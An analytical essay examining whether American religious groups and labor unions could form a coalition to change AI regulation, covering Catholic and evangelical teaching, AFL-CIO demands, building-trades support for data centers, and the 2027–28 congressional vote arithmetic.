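# Could religious and labor groups form an anti-AI coalition that changes regulation?

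## What would count as an anti-AI coalition?

In current American politics, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents that companies build on them to write, code, answer customers and sort job applicants. Religious leaders and labor unions have begun to object to how fast this software is spreading. Religious leaders worry about children, family life and people whose work is no longer in demand, and unions worry about jobs, pay and who runs the workplace. White evangelicals vote overwhelmingly Republican, while most union leaders back Democrats, so there is interest in whether the two groups could form a lasting movement that neither party could ignore.

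An anti-AI coalition would start with few federal rules in place. In September 2026 leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (President Trump has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI.") *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes the accord as a set of corporate commitments on safeguards, external audits and board oversight, with no statutory regulator to enforce them.

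### Limiting, slowing, stopping

People use "anti-AI" for three aims that call for quite different laws.

Some want to limit particular uses. A state might bar companion chatbots (AI products made for ongoing personal or emotional conversation) from serving minors, or require a person to sign off before software fires an employee. Others want to slow development as a whole through waiting periods, mandatory testing before release, or a data center moratorium (a temporary ban on building the large computing sites that AI runs on). Still others want to stop development by prohibiting companies from building systems beyond a certain level of ability, either permanently or until someone shows that it is safe.

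Many religious critics want to limit or slow AI. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, advises a chatbot app that answers questions about Catholicism. Chow (2025) reports in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that he also teaches courses on the dangers of AI companions and objects to the industry's habit of putting speed first. "Anti-AI" is an odd label for him, but any serious coalition would want him as a member.

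People who want to stop AI will usually vote for a rule that only slows it, but people who want to keep chatbots away from children may have no objection to the next model. A broad alliance will therefore probably settle on the narrowest demand its members share, and you can't tell from its size how many of them want more. This makes data center fights especially hard to interpret. One neighbor signs the petition because of the electricity bill and another because fewer computing sites mean slower AI, and only the second wants what people who study catastrophic risk would recognize as a slowdown.

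### Opinion, organization, coalition

Organization lets people act on the opinions they give pollsters. It consists of members, money, staff, regular meetings, and leaders who can speak for the rest. A coalition is a group of separate organizations that act together on shared demands. Two groups that only hold similar views or make similar statements are not a coalition.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly gathering of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths. According to Chow, a working group from the network shaped the final text of a bill on AI companions by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The network is clearly organized, and it is arguably already a coalition among religious groups, but Chow's list of participants includes no unions.

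Some forms of joint action also require more commitment than others. Signing a common letter takes an afternoon. Sharing staff and money requires more commitment, and turning down a separate deal requires the most. If an employer group offered unions generous severance terms on condition that they dropped the churches' demands, the unions' answer would be better evidence of their commitment to the coalition than any number of letters.

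### What people object to, and how much it weighs

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from their opinions about it. AI has almost no salience for a voter who tells pollsters it needs stricter rules but chooses a senator based on grocery prices.

A shift in evangelical opinion about AI might not change how evangelicals vote. White evangelicals' approval of Trump fell from 78% in January 2025 to 58% in the autumn of 2026, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026). Yet in November 82% of them voted for Republican House candidates, about the same share as had backed Trump two years before.

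The objections come in three kinds. The first is displacement, the loss of paid work, or of tasks within a job, to machines or software. An insurer that dismisses half its clerks because software now settles claims has displaced them. Displacement can also be partial, as when a publisher keeps its translators but pays them less to correct machine drafts.

Meaning-loss is the worry that people lose purpose, skill or community when machines take over their work, even if something else replaces their income. If the insurer paid its former clerks a full salary for life, some might still miss the work and the people they did it with. Baggot raised this worry when he told Chow "I don't think it's enough to simply throw money at" displaced workers, because labor also brings inner growth and community ties.

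Religious and labor critics say AI must not override dignity, the worth every person has regardless of usefulness. Suppose software fires a warehouse worker who finds a better job the next morning. The worker suffers no lasting displacement and probably little loss of meaning, but critics would still object that no human heard the worker's side.

These concerns have different remedies, and a coalition could split over which to pursue. Severance and retraining address displacement but do little about the loss of meaning, so a cash settlement might satisfy a union's members without addressing Baggot's concern. A rule requiring that a person make certain decisions would protect dignity and also preserve some jobs, so it looks like a more promising goal for the two sides to share.

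### How big are the groups?

American unions had 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10.0% of wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In 1983 the figures were 17.7 million and 20.1%. Union contracts cover another 1.8 million workers who don't belong. Members divide almost evenly between government and private employers, but the rates are far apart: 32.9% of public-sector workers against 5.9% in the private sector. (A government shutdown stopped the survey in October 2025, so small changes from the previous year mean little.)

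Where union members work matters as much as how many there are. Among teachers and librarians, 32.5% belong to unions, compared with 0.8% of workers in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Those three industries consist largely of the desk work that language models do best. If AI displaces people there first, most of them will have no union to turn to, and a coalition that relies on displaced workers for members may struggle to recruit them. Membership also varies by state, from below 5% of workers to nearly 25%, so unions can put strong pressure on some state legislatures but very little on others.

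White evangelical Protestants are 13% of adults, according to the Public Religion Research Institute's yearly census of American religion, which sampled 40,000 people (PRRI 2026). They cast a larger share of votes, 17% in the 2026 midterms, although Contreras (2026) warns that the surveys define the group differently. Their share of votes was 23% in 2024. Midterm electorates differ from presidential ones, which may explain some of the drop, but not very much, because the share in the 2022 midterms was 24%. The claim that white evangelicals make up a quarter of American voters, still common in late 2025, is out of date.

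Catholics are the largest of the three groups, at about a fifth of adults. Catholic News Agency's *Pew data profiles demographics, beliefs, and practices of U.S. Catholics* gives nearly 20%, or some 50 million people, from Pew's 2023–24 survey. PRRI's figures for white, Hispanic and other Catholics add up to about 22% for 2025. If Catholics turned out at the average rate, they cast roughly a fifth of the midterm vote. Their share can't have been more than a third, since Protestants and other Christians made up 40% of voters in the Fox News Voter Poll and people with no religion made up 27%. In the same poll, Catholics split 50–49 for Democrats, after backing Trump 55–44 in 2024. Of the two religious groups, then, Catholics are the one whose votes either party can plausibly win.

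Adding these numbers together would count some people twice, such as Catholic nurses who belong to a union. The numbers also measure different kinds of membership. The 50 million Catholics are a large share of the country's little over 250 million adults, while the 14.7 million union members are under 6%. But union members pay dues and elect officers who bargain for them, whereas some people who identify with a religion take no part in it. Only 26% of Americans attend services weekly, down from 31% in 2013, so preachers reach far fewer people on a given Sunday than the affiliation figures suggest.

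### How pressure becomes law

State legislation is the most accessible route for a regional movement. A bill needs a majority in the legislature and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A state law can also have effects beyond the state, because a company that sells one product nationwide may find it simpler to follow the strictest large state's rules than to build separate versions.

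City and county voters can use local ballot measures to block a data center, because local governments control zoning and sometimes water and power. These measures can't control how a company trains or sells a model, and state legislatures can usually overrule local decisions. In roughly half the states, citizens who collect enough signatures can also put a proposed state law on the ballot, bypassing a hostile legislature.

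Federal law can override state laws on the same subject, under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. This is called preemption. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a ceiling, as it did in 1978 when it deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating fares and routes. A president's order is weaker. It binds the states only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power, though agencies can still sue states or attach conditions to grants. The current fight is over ceilings, which is why 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress in November 2025 asking it not to preempt state AI laws. If Congress did, a coalition could lose the state laws it had won.

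### The arithmetic for 2027 and 2028

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They took 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections, according to TIME (2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, the Democratic caucus will have 56 members and the Republicans 44, a count settled by the last race (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*).

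A bare majority is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can hold one up indefinitely. Trump also keeps the veto, as Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out, and overriding it takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes and every Democrat agrees, the sums are these:

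| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto, House | 290 | 260 | 30 (28 if Democrats win both runoffs) |
| Override a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators to reach 60 votes is a realistic target. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take eleven Republican senators, a quarter of the party's caucus, and about one in six House Republicans. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by simple majority, but that would gain them little because Trump could still veto bills for the rest of this Congress. So until the end of 2028, any federal AI law needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

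Congress has ways around this. It can add a measure to a bill the president badly needs, such as the yearly defense authorization, so that he would have to veto the whole bill to reject the measure. It can also investigate, bargain over spending and, in the Senate, refuse to confirm nominees. The same hurdles help a coalition that is trying to block a law. Industry also needs 60 senators and a Democratic House to pass a preemption law, so blocking such a law is much easier in this Congress than enacting a federal rule.

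The need for Republican votes makes the religious half of the coalition valuable. White evangelicals were nearly a third of Trump's winning coalition in 2024. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told Chow that faith leaders have real influence with members of Congress on the right. But religious voters may have little leverage. Andrew Whitehead, a sociologist at Indiana University Indianapolis, told Mesa there was no evidence of white evangelicals ever moving away from the Republican Party. A senator has little reason to fear voters who won't leave the party, unless they might back a primary challenger or stay home.

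### Four conditions

Four conditions would have to hold for a coalition of religious and labor groups to change regulation. A modest state law could pass with some of them only half met, but a federal statute over Trump's veto would require all four to be almost fully met.

1. The issue moves votes. Some candidates have to lose over AI, or believe they could. Small lobbies often win without this when nobody is fighting them, but AI companies have money and access. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with Trump, according to a Reuters report that Franzen cites.
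2. The groups share specific demands. Agreement that technology should serve people doesn't count. A clause that a bishop and a union president would both defend, in the same words, does.
3. They act through joint organization, with common staff, money or strategy, and they hold together when one side gets a separate offer. Parallel campaigns that happen to want the same vote fall short of this.
4. Their bills survive legislatures, executives and courts. A bill that passes one chamber has changed nothing yet, and neither has a statute that a governor vetoes, a judge blocks or Congress preempts before it takes effect.

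## Why do religious groups want limits on AI?

The Catholic Church has made the most detailed religious case for limiting AI. On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), his first encyclical, a formal letter setting out a pope's teaching. He had signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). A year earlier, Leo XIV had told the cardinals who had just elected him that he took his name mainly from Leo XIII, and that AI was part of another industrial revolution.

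### From the factory to the chatbot

In 1891, Pope Leo XIII took positions that annoyed both sides of industrial politics. He defended private property and condemned socialism, but he also supported workers' associations and wanted the state to protect laborers who couldn't protect themselves.

Pope Leo XIII's argument about wages in *Rerum Novarum* is still a good introduction to Catholic thinking on automation. He wrote that work is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a worker's strength belongs to the worker, and if work were only personal, the worker would be free to accept any wage, or none. But it is also necessary, because most people have to work to live. He concluded that an employer who pays less than a living wage does wrong even if the worker agreed to the rate, because the worker had no real choice.

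Leo XIV has a similarly mixed view of technology. According to the Vatican's short summary, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he values it as an expression of human creativity but objects when it becomes "the absolute criterion of judgment." He contrasts two building projects from the Bible, the Tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem. Both take skill and planning, but they differ in whom the work serves, so the comparison doesn't treat building itself as the problem.

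Pope Leo argues that AI has no experiences, values or feelings, and so should not hold responsibility over people. Making AI more capable doesn't weaken this argument. Even if software could predict better than any judge which defendants will commit new crimes, Leo would still object to letting it decide who goes to jail.

That position could lead to more people being jailed than necessary. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), estimated from New York City arrest records that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. A defendant whom the algorithm would have released might not care much that a human made the mistake. The natural Catholic reply is that a judge can read the prediction and still be responsible for the decision. That works only if judges weigh the prediction rather than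 ignoring it or approving whatever the software recommends.

Leo then argues in the encyclical that truth, work and freedom need protecting. He worries that people will lose the ability to tell real from fake, that efficiency will strip work of its "human and relational value," and that digital dependence lets companies collect huge amounts of data. In a separate chapter on war, he fears that militaries will automate decisions about life and death.

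As remedies, he asks for just rules, shared responsibility and education. Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) describes this as a call for robust regulation. But most of these worries concern how people use AI, and a company could in principle resolve them and still train larger models. Someone who wants to slow or stop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would find an ally here on human control, but a much less certain one on the pace of development.

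### Why a check doesn't settle it

Many people who expect AI to displace workers propose taxing the gains and sending everyone money. This would leave a Catholic critic who follows Leo XIII's distinction between the necessary and personal sides of work unsatisfied. The payments would provide the income people need to live but do nothing for the personal side of work.

Pope John Paul II developed that second side in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), his encyclical on work. He distinguished work in the objective sense (the tools, techniques and output) from work in the subjective sense (the person who does it and is shaped by it), and argued that the person comes first. Full automation with generous compensation reverses that order by keeping the output and removing the worker. However well the insurer paid its clerks, nobody would need their judgment. Leo XIV is describing this kind of loss when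 he warns about work losing its human and relational value.

There is some evidence that losing work does this kind of damage. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had much more free time but did less. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. But relief payments were far below the old wages, so poverty may explain much of the apathy, and the study doesn't show how people would live without work on a full income.

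The Catholic belief that dignity doesn't depend on usefulness also weakens the Church's objection, because it implies that losing a job can't take dignity away. Retired people, parents at home and contemplative nuns don't have paid jobs, and the Church doesn't think their lives are empty. A believer could accept this and reply that people still need to contribute something, which seems right, but the contribution needn't be a paid job. So the objection is strong against a plan that offers only money and much weaker against one that also offers useful things to do.

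### What the bishops have asked for

The US bishops were lobbying on AI before Leo wrote his encyclical. On June 9, 2025, six committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) sent Congress a letter of principles covering family life, labor, health care, education, politics, war and the environment. Jersey Catholic's *AI FUTURESCAPE* lists some concerns that are close to union demands, including job displacement and the misuse of AI in screening job applicants, and others that appeal more to family groups, such as protecting children from online abuse. The chairmen also mentioned data centers' energy use, and the National Catholic Reporter quoted them as wanting policy to state that human control over any weapon is essential.

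That September, Archbishop Borys Gudziak, who chaired the bishops' committee on domestic justice, devoted the conference's Labor Day statement to AI. He said that "immigrant workers, farm laborers, low-wage earners, and young people" often suffer most from economic disruption, according to the USCCB's *Protect the Dignity of Workers as Use of Artificial Intelligence Increases*. This list is somewhat at odds with the work language models do best. For example, it doesn't obviously include insurance clerks, except perhaps young ones.

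The bishops' communications committee also supports a legislative framework that "promotes the moral agency of humans in decision-making" and covers data protection, accountability, bias and effects on employment, according to the USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*. Dozens of bills could fit that description.

Gina Christian (2026) reported in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* that the US bishops' conference created an AI task force in September 2026, and that its bishops were already meeting technology leaders and lawmakers. The task force's chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú, leads the diocese of San Jose, in Silicon Valley. Three academics advise the task force, including Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America whose main interest is keeping humans at the center of health care. In a conference video quoted by Newsday, Cantú conceded that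 people who doubt the bishops' grasp of technology have a point, and added that the bishops were learning quickly.

On November 18 Cantú told the bishops' fall assembly in Baltimore that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI" and would keep advocating for workers, Newsday reports. Rules on use would cover a chatbot that talks to a child or software that rejects a job applicant. Rules on development could also reach the training of the model, which is where safety policy (rules meant to reduce catastrophic risk, such as testing and audits) mostly applies. Cantú may not have meant anything so specific, but his wording gives people who work on safety policy a reason to ask him for a meeting. *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop* (Christian, 2026) summarizes his remarks to the bishops as a warning that time to exert human oversight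 is running out.

The same assembly revised the conference's guidelines for socially responsible investment by a vote of 217 to 0, with one abstention, according to Christian (2026), in *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*. The previous version, in 2021, drew ten votes against and five abstentions, according to InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión* (2026). The bishops evidently agree on this text, though they disagree about many other things.

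Under the new guidelines, the conference won't invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person," and it will press companies to support workers displaced by automation. Depending on how its investment managers interpret "fail to safeguard," the rule could exclude most large technology companies or none. The bishops treated private prisons more harshly at the same meeting, voting to divest from them (Hertzler-McCain, 2026, *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons, pass guidelines on AI*). Archbishop Shelton Fabre, who presented the guidelines, called shareholder action an important strategy, and investors must keep their shares to vote them. Dioceses and religious orders don't have to follow the guidelines, so the financial pressure will probably be small.

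The USCCB's leaflet *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* comes closer to language the bishops could share with unions. One step is "Ensure Human Beings Are Responsible for Decision-Making," which a union negotiator could use in contract talks almost unchanged.

### The evangelical case

Evangelicals have no pope and no single body of social teaching, so their positions come from denominations, advocacy groups and individual pastors. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signers denied that a person's worth comes down to economic contribution. They also warned against using AI as a reason to move toward "lives of pure leisure," even if society became rich enough to allow it. This resembles the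 Catholic objection to replacing work with cash payments, though the reasoning differs.

The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, passed their own resolution in June 2023. The delegates said they wanted to approach AI with hope rather than "uncritical embrace or fearful rejection." They asked that human dignity be central to any regulation, called on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care, and urged Baptists to help shape it early instead of reacting after it had changed their communities. The resolution records the view of the delegates at that meeting, and neither congregations nor the next year's delegates have to act on it.

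In May 2025, two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump wrote to him about AI. Johnnie Moore had advised him informally during his first term, and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a network of Hispanic churches, had prayed at his 2017 inauguration. They supported rapidly developing AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They also cited Pope Leo's concerns. Moore and Rodriguez drew the same line between useful tools and uncontrollable agents as people who worry about catastrophic risk, and Republican politicians were used to listening to both men.

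The letter's distinction is hard to put into practice because companies increasingly use the same model to help design drugs and to work for days on its own. A rule that allowed the first use and forbade the second would have to require tests of what a model can do and limit how independently it can act. Neither Moore nor Rodriguez tried to write such a rule.

Most evangelical lobbying on AI has focused on companion chatbots. These worry parents whatever they believe about machine intelligence, because a teenager can form a romantic attachment to one or confide in it instead of in a friend, parent or pastor. Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, on which the Faith Family Technology network's working group advised, would keep such products away from minors. The issue suits evangelical groups because it extends their long-standing work on pornography and social media. Labor has much less reason to take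 it up, because teenagers' use of these chatbots doesn't threaten union members' jobs, though teachers and counselors might see it differently.

Some of the strongest religious language about AI concerns idolatry, the worship of a man-made thing in place of God. People in the technology industry have encouraged this criticism by describing AI in religious terms. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a religious organization to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence." In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the company's goal as "magic intelligence in the sky." *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI and human intelligence, warns that people may turn to AI as a substitute for God, and that they would really be worshiping themselves.

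People who object to AI on theological grounds, such as idolatry, are hard to win over with concessions, because safety tests and severance packages don't address their objection. The objection is also hard to turn into law. Courts would have trouble with a statute whose stated purpose was preventing idolatry, so even the believers who feel this most strongly will need to argue in public about children, jobs or control.

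### Other traditions

Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly signed on to shared principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government. The Rome Call's principles include transparency, inclusion, accountability and privacy. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed it in January 2023. Leaders of Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and other communities joined them at a ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024.

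The Rome Call has an impressive range of signatories, but it asks little of them. The companies that signed took on no legal duty, and none of these religious leaders represents many American voters. Still, it shows that religious bodies can agree on wording about AI despite theological divides much deeper than the one between Catholics and Baptists.

Some American Protestants use their investments as the bishops do. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), a mainline denomination despite its name, includes AI in its investment screening and shareholder advocacy. The ELCA's *issue paper artificial intelligence* opens with Pope Francis on the need for proper human control over the choices AI programs make, although quoting a pope on policy would have been unusual for Lutherans during most of the past five centuries.

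In March 2024, leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for the church's own use of AI, without asking legislators to act. They committed the church to using AI in ways that support people's connection with God without replacing it, and to telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

### Believers who want more AI

Churches are employers, charities and publishers as well as moral critics, and many of them use AI. In August 2026, Catholic Charities USA's *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool* (2026) offered local agencies an ethics guide for choosing AI applications. It lists possible uses including translation, disaster relief, case management, client intake and mental health services, several of which are now caseworkers' jobs. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven US patients each day, by the Catholic Health Association's count, and Camosy's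 comments to the Associated Press imply that they will use AI to improve results. A nurses' union bargaining with a Catholic hospital over software would be dealing with the Church as both its employer and its ally.

In June 2023, more than 300 people in the German town of Fürth attended a Protestant service written mostly by ChatGPT and delivered by avatars on a screen. Some found it interesting, and others said it had no heart.

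A few prominent Christians think their faith favors developing AI quickly. Pat Gelsinger, who ran the chipmaker Intel until 2024 and then became executive chairman of Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, has said he hopes his work will hasten Christ's return. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, argued in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that an Antichrist could win power by exploiting fear of technological catastrophe, including from AI, to build a world government. In Thiel's account, Christians should fear the people asking for global controls on AI. There's little sign that many churchgoers agree, but Thiel's money and close ties to leading Republicans matter more for legislation.

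AI companies have also been courting churches. Newsday reports that executives are increasingly asking religious leaders for advice as they debate how to build models with good morals. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation of Leo's encyclical, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026) covers the bishops' task force, partly because of the task force's conversations with technology companies.

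Bishops who admit they know little about technology have good reason to talk to the people who build it, but advising companies could take the place of pressuring them. A company can take the clergy's advice on how its chatbot answers questions about grief and still lobby against a bill on layoffs. The meetings with executives will look more like leverage if the bishops' conference endorses a specific bill that those executives oppose.

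### Do people in the pews listen?

The closest test is an earlier encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, which Pope Francis published in June 2015. It called for urgent action on climate change and prompted many American surveys. In *The Francis Effect* (2015), Edward Maibach and colleagues found that 35% of American Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views on global warming, compared with 17% of Americans overall. That is a large effect if these self-reports are accurate, but people often misjudge what influenced their views.

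Nan Li and colleagues were more skeptical in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016). They compared surveys from just before and after the encyclical, and found that having heard of it was not by itself associated with greater concern about the climate. Responses depended on political ideology. Conservatives who knew about the encyclical were less concerned, and conservative Catholics who knew about it rated the pope as less credible on the subject.

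Evangelical clergy have had similar trouble with immigration. Many national evangelical leaders spent years arguing for a path to legal status. In a 2015 poll by Lifeway Research, the Southern Baptists' polling organization, 12% of evangelicals said the Bible influenced their views on immigration most, and 5% said their local church did.

Clergy may find it easier to persuade people about AI than about climate change. By 2015, when *Laudato Si'* was published, most Americans already knew which party they agreed with on climate change. Opinions about AI are newer and don't yet divide neatly by party, and clergy tend to have more influence before an issue becomes partisan. They would lose some of that influence if Trump made support for AI companies a test of loyalty, and Catholic conservatives might then respond to *Magnifica Humanitas* as they did to *Laudato Si'*.

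Clergy can also influence policy without persuading their congregations. A bishop who visits a senator represents hospitals, schools and charities in the senator's state, and the White House will read a letter from a pastor who helped elect the president. Legislators usually have to guess what churchgoers think about a new subject, and they may well believe what religious leaders tell them.

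## What do unions want, and where do they disagree?

American unions mostly agree about how employers should use AI at work, but they disagree about whether companies should keep building the data centers that run it. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, has written down most of what they agree on. It lobbies and endorses candidates for its member unions, but can't negotiate their contracts or order them to support a bill. It claims nearly 15 million workers, a figure that presumably includes retirees, since the government counts fewer union members in the whole country, including those in unions outside the federation, such as the Teamsters.

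### The AFL-CIO's demands

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI, which combines eight principles with a campaign to train and mobilize members. The most specific demands concern software that watches and judges workers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation objects to surveillance systems that alert managers when someone says "union," and to employers who punish people for not smiling enough. It wants employers to tell workers what data they collect and to get their consent first. It also wants workers to be able to appeal AI-driven decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and it wants a person to review automated decisions.

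Under these rules, a warehouse worker fired by software could appeal to a person. How much that helps depends on the reviewer. A manager told to clear two hundred recommendations a day will approve nearly all of them. The federation seems aware of this, since it also asks for explanations that workers can understand and for fines large enough to change what companies do. It also wants workers to be free to overrule AI in dangerous situations, so that a nurse who thinks the software is wrong about a patient can ignore it without fear of punishment.

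The AFL-CIO's demands on job displacement are milder than its rhetoric might suggest. It wants advance notice of job cuts, income support and retraining, much as unions did when factories moved abroad. It doesn't ask Congress to forbid private companies from replacing workers with software. It wants stricter rules for government, to stop officials from using technology as an excuse to eliminate positions. A resolution before the August 2026 convention of AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government employees, blamed federal budget cuts for giving officials a reason to do that (AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026)).

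The AFL-CIO went further at its own convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. Its resolution *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026) demanded that employers bargain over both the development and the deployment of AI. Under current law, employers generally have to bargain over the effects of automation, such as severance, but they often dispute whether they must bargain over the decision to automate. A duty to bargain over the decision as well would let unions object before layoffs, though employers wouldn't have to agree.

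The resolution also backs the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters, tried to interest other unions in the subject with an appeal that applied to call center workers about as well as to actors. The appeal, made at the convention and reprinted in *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026), began with "If your voice can be copied" and went on to people whose data or work could train their own replacements.

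Delegates passed a separate resolution against electronic shelf labels and surveillance pricing, which uses data about shoppers to decide what to charge them. The North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* cites grocery workers' hours and higher food prices as the reasons. This may be one of the easiest demands to win support for outside the labor movement, because almost everyone buys groceries.

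The AFL-CIO has much less to offer people who worry about catastrophic risk. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labor federation and co-chairs the AFL-CIO's state task force on AI, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in the press release launching the initiative. But none of the eight principles mentions frontier AI or a power to halt a dangerous model. The closest they come to safety policy is a demand that companies test AI systems before and during use, which the federation justifies by citing harm to workers and the public. A legislator could write that testing requirement broadly enough to cover loss of human control, but someone would have to persuade unions to spend effort on it.

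### Why electricians want data centers

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of construction unions, has more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. Construction workers rely on their union to find them each new project. Todd Vachon, director of a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that members without a project are basically living on unemployment benefits until those run out (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026).

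Private companies were spending about $50 billion a year on building data centers in April 2026, or 2.3% of all US construction spending, so a moratorium would leave the great majority of construction work unaffected. But the sites are very large and their owners are in a hurry, so they have good reason to sign project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a site before work starts and usually route hiring through union halls. Only about 11% of construction workers belong to a union, so unions care a lot about which projects are built under these agreements.

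OpenAI's dealings with NABTU show what each side gets. The company committed $1.5 million over five years to the unions' training and recruitment, Axios reported in *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026), but $300,000 a year is a trivial sum for either side. The unions gained more in April 2026, when NABTU (2026) announced the first project labor agreement under its national memorandum with OpenAI, for a data center campus in Michigan. In return, OpenAI gets workers it badly needs. It estimated that its plans for 2030 would take 20% more tradespeople than exist. It also gets allies at council meetings. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room."

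In September 2026, five construction unions joined a formal alliance with the industry, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, insulators and ironworkers. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the business members as OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns. The group has a multimillion-dollar budget and is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centers, and hopes they will drop moratoriums in exchange.

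This alliance is a full coalition, with shared money and a specific demand, so any religious and labor coalition that wants to slow data center construction will face opposition from unions as well as companies. In Maine, unions withdrew their support for a bill to study restrictions on data centers after legislators added a temporary ban, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The governor, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. Unions have also opposed measures short of a ban, such as proposed Illinois standards that would have made data centers supply their own energy (Fortune, 2026).

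Even so, the building trades accept a lot of regulation. NABTU (2026) supports a Senate bill, the Power for the People Act, that would set labor standards for these projects. The Laborers' union, LIUNA, opposes moratoriums but wants developers to conserve water and protect local households from higher electricity bills. Neighbors worried about their electricity bills could therefore make a deal with these unions, but people who want slower AI probably couldn't.

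### The federal moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. The Senate bill's definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs.

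The ban would last until Congress passed laws meeting certain conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, include policies to prevent job displacement, and give the public a share of the companies' wealth. Future data centers would have to create union jobs, with project labor agreements, and couldn't raise anyone's electricity bill or receive subsidies. Nearby communities could reject them.

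That last condition is a clear offer to the building trades, but they understandably turned it down. The union jobs would start only after Congress had met all the other conditions, including preventing displacement, which no industrial country has ever fully done. Given the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto, a temporary ban could easily last for years. For an electrician, the bill would mean giving up work this year for better work at some unknown date.

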